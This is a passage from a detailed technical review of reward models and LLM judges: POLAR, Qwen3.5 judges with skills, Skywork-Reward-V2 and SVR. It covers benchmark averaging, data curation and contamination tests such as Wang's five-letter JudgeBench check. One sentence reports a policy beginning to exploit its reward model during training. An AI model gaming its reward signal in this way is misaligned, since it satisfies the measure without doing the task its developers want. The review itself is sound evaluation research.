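The claim that RationaleRM has the best JudgeBench score is weaker, because the table behind it mixes two kinds of average. RationaleRM's 82.0 weights every pair equally, while the 81.0 for GRAM-R², a rival generative judge, weights the four subjects equally. Averaged over pairs, GRAM-R² leads 84.9 to 82.0, with 297 right answers to RationaleRM's 287, but averaged over subjects, RationaleRM leads 85.1 to 81.0. Skywork's table weights subjects equally, so INF-ORM's 70.2 should be compared with RationaleRM's 85.1.

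Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding only the judge's verdicts made its reasoning worse. Its overlap with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the overlap rose to 37%, but it barely changed on creative writing, which HelpSteer3 doesn't cover in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers a likely reason for the decline: models seldom reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning, but a judge choosing between two answers often picks the right one with a flawed critique.

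### Qwen3.5 chat models as judges

*Skill-RM* comes from a different Alibaba team, which builds applications on Qwen models. Chen and colleagues prompted four Qwen3.5 chat models to act as judges, without any reward training. They then gave each model a "skill", a set of files it could open as needed, with grading criteria, warnings about bias and a tool for running short Python programs.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
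|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.2 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with the skill | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with the skill | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

Even without the skill, the 27B model beats INF-ORM by 4.6 points on RewardBench 2 and by more than ten points on the other two benchmarks. But INF-ORM scores each answer separately, while the 27B model sees all four RewardBench 2 answers side by side, and the JudgeBench figures again come from 620 pairs instead of 350. All three benchmarks were also public before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so its training data may include some of their items. Chen and colleagues checked the skill files for leaked answers, but that doesn't rule out leaks in the model's training data.

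Pasting the skill's files into the prompt lowered the 27B model's average from 83.9 to 81.0, while letting the model open them as needed raised the average to 86.2. A further version reached 89.1, but its judge also received material about each question, such as evidence for the answer, which no scalar model in the comparison had.

Chen and colleagues note that the 122B model did worse than the 27B one but don't explain why. The 122B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of them. This difference can't be the full explanation, because the 35B model uses only 3 billion and still beats the 122B one on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

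The skill raised the 122B model's JudgeBench score by 18 points, or about 112 pairs, and a few general instructions are unlikely to have taught it that much about the subjects. Without it, the model may have often contradicted itself when the answers swapped places, or given verdicts that the software couldn't read, both of which lower the score. The team had also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt some more than others. Counts of contradictory and unreadable verdicts would help to identify the cause, but the paper doesn't include them.

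### The cost of a judgment

A judge uses more compute than a scalar model of the same size because it also writes an explanation, usually once for each order of the answers. *Skill-RM* doesn't report the compute per judgment, so these figures are a rough estimate. For a prompt of 200 tokens and two answers of 400 tokens each, a scalar model processes 1,200 tokens in total. A judge with 300 tokens of instructions and a 500-token explanation processes 1,800, or 3,600 for both orders.

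Computation grows roughly with the number of tokens times the number of active parameters. Qwen3.5-27B would therefore need about ten times as much computation as an 8B scalar model, but only about 15% more than the 70B INF-ORM. It would still be slower than INF-ORM because it writes its explanation one token at a time, whereas a scalar model processes the whole answer at once. The skill adds further steps, and Chen and colleagues list the overhead as a limitation. When they trained an 8B policy with the 27B judge and a skill, the judge ran on 16 GPUs and the policy's training ran on 8.

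The skill did help in training. In a smaller experiment, a policy's average score on three instruction-following tests rose from 37.0 to 40.7 with the plain 27B judge as its reward model, and to between 44.4 and 45.6 when the judge used different versions of a skill written for instruction following.

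## POLAR: a reward model that needs a reference answer

POLAR, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, is missing from the rankings so far because it can't score an answer without a reference answer. It takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns one number for how well the candidate agrees with the reference. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a score for either on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE or JudgeBench.

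### What the score means

In a simple example from the model card, *POLAR 7B*, a user asks for the capital of China and the reference answer is "Beijing." The candidate "Beijing." scores −0.57 and "Shanghai." scores −11.03.

A longer example shows how much the score depends on the reference. The prompt asks how many r's there are in "strawberry". The paper uses a one-sentence reference, which gives the number as 3. The model card uses a longer one that also spells out the word letter by letter. POLAR-7B gives nearly identical candidates these scores:

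| Candidate | Short reference | Long reference |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, says 3 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| One sentence, says 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, concludes 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, concludes 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |

The correct sentence beats the wrong one with either reference. But its score drops by more than seven points when the reference gets longer, leaving it only 0.4 points above an answer that miscounts. The score therefore mixes correctness with resemblance to the reference. That resemblance involves more than wording. In another example, a witty summary of the novel *Dune*, an accurate joke in quite different words scores −6.92, higher than a near copy of the reference with invented wizards, which scores −7.71.

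POLAR's training explains this mixture. In pretraining, one language model continued a piece of text twice and another continued it once. With one of the first model's continuations as the reference, POLAR learned to score that model's other continuation above the rival's. The laboratory generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such text from 184 models and training checkpoints, with no human labels. For fine-tuning, people ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the answers from best to worst, the loss is

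$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_1, y_2) - r(x, y_1, y_3)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the model sees the best answer each time it scores one of the other two.

### Why the usual benchmarks don't fit

Lambert and colleagues supply a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer in each RewardBench item, but POLAR also needs a reference answer. If the chosen answer were used as the reference, POLAR would compare that answer with itself, and a program that only checked whether two texts were identical would score 100.

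Some of the newer benchmarks, such as PPE correctness and RM-Bench, have extra correct answers that could serve as the reference. But if the reference were the same RM-Bench answer in another style, it would still contain the fact that separates right from wrong, so the test would measure whether the model can spot a difference between two texts.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 has extra correct answers that could serve as references, but its scoring rule would probably count against POLAR. With the short strawberry reference, the scores of the three fully correct answers in the paper span 7.2 points, while the lowest is only about 3 points above the highest-scoring answer with the wrong number. That margin is too small to pass the second Ties check.

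### The preference test that its makers used

Dou and colleagues adapted RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with several ranked answers each. They added real user queries with human-ranked answers, but did not state how many queries they added. The top-ranked answer served as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-ranked answer above the third-ranked one.

This setup favours POLAR in two ways. It is exactly the task in POLAR's fine-tuning, although the team removed items that overlapped with the training data. The team also used the test's own labels to pick the references, so POLAR always saw an answer that the labeller liked. (Six of POLAR's authors had also worked on RMB.)

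The five baselines were two Skywork models from 2024, two InternLM2-Reward models and a 72B version of WorldPM. Dou and colleagues scored them with and without the reference in the prompt, and kept the better result. They also trained versions of POLAR without its pretraining, and tested a simple alternative that measures how similar a candidate is to the reference with an OpenAI embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent:

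| Model | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | – | 76.3 |
| POLAR-7B, no pretraining | 70.8 | 76.5 |
| POLAR-1.8B | – | 74.0 |
| POLAR-1.8B, no pretraining | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.4 | 70.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| Embedding similarity | – | 65.5 |

POLAR-7B beats Skywork's model by 3.9 points, InternLM2-20B by 9.6 and WorldPM by 5.8. The paper doesn't give the number of items in each category, but the percentages are consistent with a total of about 2,400, which would make the standard error of one score about 0.9 points. The 7B model's lead over Skywork is therefore probably real, but the 1.8B model's lead of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

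POLAR leads on this test because it uses a reference answer. A 7B model that the laboratory trained on the same fine-tuning data without references scored 70.8, below Skywork's 72.4. Pretraining, which used 912 GPUs for a week, did not change the 7B model's accuracy on this test.

The paper's abstract highlights much larger gains, from 54.8 to 81.0 on science and technology questions and from 57.9 to 85.5 on creative writing. Those baseline scores are too low, because with the reference, InternLM2-20B got 60.7 on the science questions, and both it and Skywork's 27B model got 60.5 on creative writing. Against these scores, POLAR-7B leads by about 20 and 25 points. Judging by the percentages, the two categories appear to have only 84 and 76 items, but the leads are still too large to be luck. However, embedding similarity alone scores 72.9 and 78.1 in these categories, so anything that can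 compare a candidate with the reference has a large advantage there. On harmlessness, which seems to make up more than half the test, POLAR-7B leads Skywork's model by only 1.6 points.

Dou and colleagues also overstate how little labelled data POLAR needs. They compare its 150,000 examples with about 40 million for Skywork's 8B model, but elsewhere in the paper they give the size of Skywork's dataset as 80,000 pairs, just over half as many as POLAR used.

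### Giving other models the same reference

Skywork's 27B model and InternLM2-20B, which weren't trained to use a reference, both lost about two points when given one. The prompt called the reference a "desired output" and asked for a unique response, which is an odd way to tell a scalar reward model what a good answer contains. Giving these models the reference doesn't put them on equal terms with a model trained to use one on 150,000 examples.

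Generative judges adapt more easily because a prompt can include instructions for using the reference. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such judges with and without reference answers on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74.6 to 79.3 and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8 to 86.1. It also changed the order of the judges. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from almost three points ahead of Qwen3-14B to almost three behind.

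References didn't help with drafting legal documents, where there are many good answers. GPT-4o lost three points and Kimi-K2.5 lost five, though with only 124 pairs these drops could be noise. Some of the gains in other categories may also come from how Huang and colleagues made the labels. Their annotators based the marking criteria partly on the reference answers, so giving a judge the reference also gives it information about the marking scheme.

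### Results in reinforcement learning

The stronger evidence for POLAR comes from using it to train policies. Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four language models on 1.25 million prompts. For each prompt, a model picked at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answer. The scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
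|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM-72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Even the small POLAR model beats every baseline with all four policies. The figures are averages over several random seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between seeds.

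About 60% of Llama's improvement with POLAR-7B comes from three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, in which a language model grades the answers. POLAR rewarded Llama for answers that resembled those of strong language models, and language-model graders may score that style higher. But Llama also improved on tests with fixed answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 51.8 to 56.0 with POLAR-7B and fell to 50.0 with Skywork's 27B model. Its coding average rose from 70.7 to 72.1 with POLAR-7B and fell to 58.6 with InternLM2-20B.

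To test whether the policies had simply copied GPT-4o and the other reference writers, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the references. InternLM3-8B then averaged 56.4, no better than before training, against 63.2 with POLAR-7B, so the references alone don't produce the gain. The paper doesn't include a run in which a prompted judge, or the embedding model, used the same references to give the rewards.

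Pretraining matters when the reward model is used to train a policy, unlike in the preference test. With InternLM3-8B as the policy, the 7B reward model trained without references or pretraining gave an average score of 59.7. References raised this to 60.8, and pretraining raised it to 63.2. The version with neither also trained a better policy than Skywork's 27B model, despite scoring lower on the preference test. However, its fine-tuning prompts came largely from the same public datasets as the reinforcement learning prompts, which gave it an advantage. Dou and colleagues conclude that doing well on a preference test doesn't guarantee a useful reward signal, which fits what the Berkeley trial found for RewardBench.

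All these results come from POLAR's developers. *Intern-S1* (2025), the same laboratory's later report on its large scientific model, describes POLAR-7B as the main reward for open-ended conversation. This shows the laboratory's confidence in POLAR, but the report doesn't compare it with another reward model.

References can also help an ordinary reward model during training. *Echo-N1* (2025), on training models for empathetic conversation, used WorldPM to estimate the probability that the policy's answer was better than a fixed reference. The policy began to exploit the reward model after about 4,000 samples, compared with 3,000 when trained on WorldPM's raw score. If the team used the usual Bradley-Terry formula, this method can't change which of two candidates ranks higher, so WorldPM's benchmark scores would stay the same.

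### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have one fixed model write a reference for every prompt without seeing the labels. That model should not have written any of the test's answers. POLAR was pretrained to recognise when two texts come from the same model, so if GPT-4o wrote the references, POLAR might favour GPT-4o's answers in the Chatbot Arena votes whether or not users preferred them.

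A strong reference writer raises another problem, because it solves the questions for the reward model. Take a simple program on JudgeBench that picks whichever answer reaches the same result as the reference, and guesses if neither does. If the reference is right with probability $a$, and a wrong reference matches the wrong answer with probability $m$, the program's expected accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,\frac{1-m}{2}$$

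With $a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.3$, that is 93.5%. If the writer were right only 60% of the time, the program would still score 74%, more than INF-ORM's 70.2, the highest score in the 24-model comparison. A high JudgeBench score for POLAR would therefore mean little without such a program's score on the same references.

Reference-free models would also need to be tested with the same reference answers, preferably after some fine-tuning to use them, with the results reported alongside their ordinary scores. Repeating the test with references from a weaker writer would show how much POLAR's rank depends on the writer.

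Two existing benchmarks, *LegalRewardBench* and *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), supply references, though neither includes POLAR in its main results. *VerifyBench* includes 1,000 reasoning questions, each with a reference, a right answer and a wrong one. POLAR could take this test unchanged by scoring both answers against the reference. But the questions have definite answers, and the chat model Qwen3-8B already judges 94% of the answers correctly, so the results would be weak evidence of how POLAR handles open-ended requests.

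POLAR currently has no rank on RewardBench or any of the four newer benchmarks. The closest thing to an ordinary ranking comes from the adapted RMB test, where a 7B version without references or pretraining scores 70.8, between InternLM2-20B and Skywork's 27B model. That version lacks both of the features that distinguish POLAR, so its position doesn't show where POLAR itself would rank.

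## Skywork-Reward-V2 and its reported first place on every benchmark

On 4 July 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork released Skywork-Reward-V2, a second generation of reward models. These are ordinary scalar models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so unlike POLAR they can be run on every benchmark unchanged. By Skywork's own measurements, the main 8B model scores higher on every benchmark than all 24 earlier open models, including INF-ORM, which is almost nine times its size.

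The series has eight models. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and four on Meta's Llama 3.1 or 3.2 (1, 3, 8 and 8 billion). Skywork trained seven of them on the same 26 million preference pairs. It also trained the eighth, an experimental second version of the Llama 8B model called the "40M model", on pairs it had first discarded and then relabelled.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

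Skywork collected about 40 million pairs for this dataset from more than 40 public sources and wrote no new answers. Over 99% of the pairs contain text from language models, over 95% are in English, and more than 70% concern code or requests for information. Skywork removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a round goes like this:

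1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user wants, and how to judge the answers.
2. People check a small share of the pairs, starting with Skywork's 2024 dataset. They may search the web or have a language model run code, but they make the final decision. Their labels are the "gold" set.
3. Skywork trains a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, the "silver" set, and tests it on the gold set.
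4. For each gold pair, Skywork retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and takes more of them where the reward model did badly.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Skywork merges their verdicts and adds the pairs to the silver set.

If the reward model gives probability $p$ to the answer that people preferred, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

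$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A gold pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight new pairs. A pair it gets right with 60% confidence brings in four, and a pair it gets right with 95% confidence brings in only one.

Fewer than 20 people checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs, or 0.4% of the final dataset. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide.

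The second stage involved no human labelling. Skywork filtered pairs with two reward models: the best one from the first stage, and a "gold" model trained only on human-checked pairs. Suppose a public dataset labels answer A as better than answer B. Language models judge the pair only if the best model scores B higher, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Skywork keeps the pair if the gold model scores A higher and either the best model or the language models also favour A.

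About 14 million pairs failed. For the 40M model, Skywork took some of these, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and put them back.

People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had swapped. When two of Skywork's 2024 models were used as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. If the new filter's 86% holds for the whole dataset, about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs have a label that people would reject.

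### Volume without curation

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage with parts of the method removed. The table gives average benchmark scores:

| Data up to | No curation | Machine filtering only | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided, plus swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
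| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight rounds of uncurated data added 2.2 points. Adding 12 million more uncurated pairs in the second stage left the model no better than the one trained on the starting data alone. Human guidance added 4.8 points by the eighth round. That gain rises to 8.5 points when both the human-guided and fully automatic versions also get swapped pairs, because swapping barely helps the automatic version.

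More data does help once it is curated, though the gains are largest early. The finished Llama 8B model averages about 86, so the first million pairs produced roughly half the gain over the starting score and the other 25 million produced the rest. In a training run on a preliminary 16-million-pair version of the dataset, the 8B model passed the average score of the best earlier 70B model after 290,000 pairs, less than four times the size of Skywork's 2024 dataset.

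Human labels seem to help mainly when annotators can check facts and run code, rather than rely on first impressions. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, which could easily be noise, since the sets of pairs used in this experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had the machine-written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models. Language models labelling without human examples added 0.1 points.

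Skywork also trained a separate reward model on each of nearly forty public preference datasets. The best averaged 69.4 over the seven benchmarks in Skywork's table, and a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. Some of the datasets closely match a single benchmark. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scores 69.4 on PPE preference, which uses votes from the same website. That is five points above the best of the 24 earlier models, but it scores only 52.2 on RewardBench 2 and 58.4 on RM-Bench.

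### Scores against the earlier models

The next table compares the scores of the main Llama 8B model (V2-Llama-8B) and the Qwen3 8B model (V2-Qwen3-8B) with the highest score among the 24 earlier models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best earlier model | Its score | V2-Llama-8B | Lead | V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | INF-ORM | 95.1 | 96.4 | 1.3 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | Nemotron 70B, QRM-Gemma | 76.7 | 84.1 | 7.4 | 78.2 |
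| PPE preference | INF-ORM, Nemotron 70B | 64.2 | 77.3 | 13.1 | 70.6 |
| PPE correctness | INF-ORM | 64.4 | 83.4 | 19.0 | 75.1 |
| RM-Bench | INF-ORM | 75.4 | 92.8 | 17.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | INF-ORM | 70.2 | 80.0 | 9.8 | 73.4 |

V2-Llama-8B's lead on RewardBench is necessarily small because the previous best score was 95.1. Its leads on the other benchmarks are too large for sampling error to explain. The two PPE leads are still large, though they shrink to about 11 and 14 points against Athene-RM-70B, which Skywork's table omits.

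On RM-Bench, most of V2-Llama-8B's gain over INF-ORM comes from the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer. V2-Llama-8B gets 86.5% of these right, while INF-ORM gets 54.0%. From easy to hard comparisons, V2-Llama-8B's accuracy falls by 10.5 points and INF-ORM's by 38.

RewardBench 2 shows a more uneven improvement:

| Domain | INF-ORM | V2-Llama-8B | V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
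| Factuality | 74.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 41.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 |
| Math | 69.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 96.4 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 86.2 | 81.2 | 72.9 |

More than half of V2-Llama-8B's lead over INF-ORM comes from Precise Instruction Following, one of the smallest domains. On Ties, V2-Llama-8B does worse than INF-ORM and slightly worse than Skywork's 27B model from 2024. The new data evidently taught it to find the better answer more often, but not to give equally good answers similar scores.

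### Seventh on the old benchmark, first on the new ones

V2-Qwen3-8B would rank seventh on the original RewardBench if it joined the 24 earlier models, just behind Skywork's first 27B model. It would rank first on all the newer benchmarks. Its leads on RewardBench 2 (1.5 points) and JudgeBench (3.2 points) could be due to chance, but its leads on RM-Bench and both PPE tests are too large for that.

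The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, is a more extreme case. It would rank 19th on RewardBench and 16th on RewardBench 2, but first on both PPE tests and second on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Its low score on RewardBench 2 is largely due to Ties, where it scores 34.0. The larger Qwen3 models score 48.7, 67.4 and 72.9 on Ties, in order of size. The 1.7B model beats INF-ORM on every benchmark except RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

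A developer who relied on RewardBench alone would therefore have ranked six models above V2-Qwen3-8B, even though all six score lower on every newer test. Those six models are also larger, with at least 27 billion parameters each, so backbone size can't explain V2-Qwen3-8B's advantage.

### Two ways to average JudgeBench

Skywork claims first place among open reward models. Some generative judges score higher on JudgeBench, although the size of the gap, and in one case which model is ahead, depends on how one averages the results.

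Skywork gives the four categories that Tan and colleagues assembled equal weight, which is called macro averaging. Micro averaging gives every pair equal weight. If a model gets $c_k$ of the $n_k$ pairs in category $k$ right, the two scores are

$$\text{macro} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{micro} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Converting Skywork's percentages back into pairs gives whole numbers that add up to 350, so the category sizes are right. Here is the 40M model beside o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting:

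| Category | Pairs | 40M model, right | o3-mini (high), right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 123 | 104 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 77 | 88 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 50 | 49 |
| Coding | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| All pairs | 350 | 286 | 283 |
| **Macro average** | | **83.4** | **86.2** |
| **Micro average** | | **81.7** | **80.9** |

o3-mini leads by 2.8 points on the macro average and trails by 0.8 on the micro average. Under macro averaging, one coding pair moves the score by 0.60 points and one knowledge pair by 0.16. So the six extra coding pairs that o3-mini gets right outweigh the 19 extra knowledge pairs that the 40M model gets right. Neither average is wrong. A developer whose users mostly ask factual questions would care more about the micro average, and one who wants equal strength in each subject would prefer the macro.

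Overall, the two are about level, only three pairs apart. They differ more by category, with the 40M model ahead on knowledge and o3-mini ahead on reasoning and code. o3-mini is also scored under JudgeBench's stricter swapped-order rule for judges.

The main model's rank against o3-mini at medium effort also depends on the measure used. V2-Llama-8B has a lower macro average, 80.0 against 81.9, but gets more pairs right, 275 against 268. RationaleRM gets 287 pairs right, 12 more than V2-Llama-8B and one more than the 40M model.

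Liu and colleagues also combined the language models that had labelled their data into a single judge and tested it. This judge scores higher than the 40M model on JudgeBench (87.8 against 83.4) and PPE correctness (89.6 against 87.2), but lower on the other benchmarks, including PPE preference (75.7 against 79.8), which is based on users' votes.

### The leaderboards and the rivals of 2026

LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative model that checks answers against written criteria, led RewardBench 2 with a score of 82.1 just before V2's release. V2-Llama-8B scored two points higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues noted in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that V2-Llama-8B still led the leaderboard in March 2026.

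Skywork-Reward-V2's reported first place on the original RewardBench doesn't seem to be on the public leaderboard. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists some of the leaderboard's ranks from September 2025, with QRM-Gemma third and Skywork's 27B v0.2 fourth, the same as in early 2025. A new entry with Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 96.4 would have moved both down.

Newer scalar models have not obviously caught up. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports a comparison in which V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest average, 76.9, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.5. However, the V2 scores come from Skywork's paper, and the table doesn't include V2-Llama-8B.

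Generative judges have done better, though a Qwen3.5-27B judge using the skill files of Chen and colleagues led by only 0.9 points on RewardBench 2, with a score of 85.0. In June 2026 an automated tracker, Wizwand's *Reward Modeling*, listed much higher scores of 92.1 on RewardBench 2 and 93.3 on JudgeBench. It still ranked the 40M model first on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE preference. Such trackers can mix results from different test protocols, so these figures are a weak basis for a ranking.

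Skywork-Reward-V2's clearest loss in a single domain is on Precise Instruction Following, to SVR, the judge that Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Support Vector Rubrics*. SVR relies on a fixed bank of 1,024 written criteria, such as whether a list has exactly the number of items the user requested. To build the bank, the researchers showed a language model pairs of answers and asked what made the chosen one better. After each round of training, they looked for pairs that the criteria got wrong or barely right, and had the model write new criteria for those.

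For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria. A language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, then compares the two answers on each, and the total is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i\, z_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the prompt, $w_i$ its general importance and $z_i$ the result of the comparison. Meeting a criterion that the other answer fails counts for 1, and being the better of the two on it adds 0.25. Suppose a user asks for five items. Answer A lists five, and answer B lists six in a neater layout. On the number of items, $z$ is 1.25 in A's favour. On layout both pass but B is better, so $z$ is −0.25. If $\alpha_i w_i$ is 0.3 for the number of items and 0.5 for layout, $F$ is $0.375 - 0.125 = 0.25$, and A wins.

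Sun and colleagues report these scores on five of the six RewardBench 2 domains:

| Domain | V2-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-120B alone | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 64.1 | 67.5 | 81.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 83.3 | 72.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The criteria account for most of SVR's 17.8-point lead over V2-Llama-8B on instruction following, since the underlying judge, GPT-OSS-120B, leads by only 3.4 points without them. In mathematics, the whole lead comes from the judge.

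SVR and V2-Llama-8B may have been scored by different rules. Sun and colleagues describe all their results as pairwise accuracy, but V2-Llama-8B's scores clearly follow Ai2's rule of one right answer against three wrong ones. SVR's task would have been easier if it had faced only one wrong answer at a time. But RM-R1, another judge in the same table, scores 29.5 on instruction following, far below the 50 expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that the judges also faced all three wrong answers.

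The criteria made the judge worse on safety, where SVR trails V2-Llama-8B by 24 points. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, compared with 298 for instruction following, because the preference data behind them contained few refusals. V2-Llama-8B averages 90.3 across the twelve scores that Sun and colleagues report from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, while SVR averages 87.2. SVR has its largest advantage on RubricBench, where it scores 82.8 and V2-Llama-8B scores 61.0. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs selected because their surface features mislead judges.

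## Whether Skywork-Reward-V2's scores reflect general ability

V2-Llama-8B is probably a better judge than the open models before it, though by less than its scores on RM-Bench and PPE suggest. One experiment on JudgeBench suggests overfitting in the 40M model, and the V2 models lead older ones by only a few points on a 2026 benchmark. Skywork did not release the training pairs with the models, so outsiders have had to look for contamination indirectly.

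### Zhilin Wang's case for doubt

Zhilin Wang set out doubts about the scores in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, an essay from July 2025, the month of Skywork-Reward-V2's release. The essay doesn't list Wang's employer, but Wang is the first author of the papers behind Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset and its 70B Nemotron reward model, so the criticism comes from a competitor.

Part of the argument is about incentives. Benchmark developers publish their prompts, answers and labels, so anyone can train on them. A team that does this is much more likely to be caught if it releases its training data than if it releases only its model. If a leaderboard ranks both kinds of team together, the more open one is at a disadvantage and may give up. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad.

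The evidence about V2 itself is circumstantial. Nearly all of the benchmarks except RewardBench 2 had been public since October 2024, so their items could have ended up in the 40 million pairs that Skywork collected. Wang also thought the overlap in Skywork's 2024 data showed that the team knew how to select data that raises benchmark scores. The new scores also looked too good, because an 8B model that reads each answer once was matching reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per question on JudgeBench.

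Wang also finds it odd that one model leads on every benchmark when scores on different benchmarks are barely correlated. The correlation between PPE preference and RewardBench 2 scores, for example, is only 0.03. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation in the 24-model comparison is 0.04 but rises to 0.31 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose PPE score is doubtful. Better training data could also raise both scores, even if earlier models tended to do well on one or the other.

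### The five-letter test

Wang then looked for fitting directly. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, so an answer that picks K ends in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. The answers still stated the chosen option elsewhere, so a model that judges the content should have scored about the same.

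| Model | Original | Without the five letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 40M model | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2-Llama-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork's 8B v0.2 (2024) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| Skywork's 8B v0.1 (2024) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |

Four of the five models lose about five points, so a drop of that size provides little evidence about contamination. These models compute their score at the last token, so a clear final answer just before it may help.

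The 40M model loses 21 pairs and V2-Llama-8B loses 7, a difference of roughly two to three standard errors, depending on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Wang treats this as a sign of possible gaming, not as proof. The two models differ mainly in the discarded pairs that Skywork relabelled and put back, so those pairs are the most likely source of the problem.

V2-Llama-8B beats Skywork's 8B v0.2 by 15 points with the letters and 16 without them, so familiarity with this template doesn't explain its lead. The test can't detect whether a model has learned the underlying questions, which come from MMLU-Pro and don't normally include the instruction.

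### The gap between Llama and Qwen

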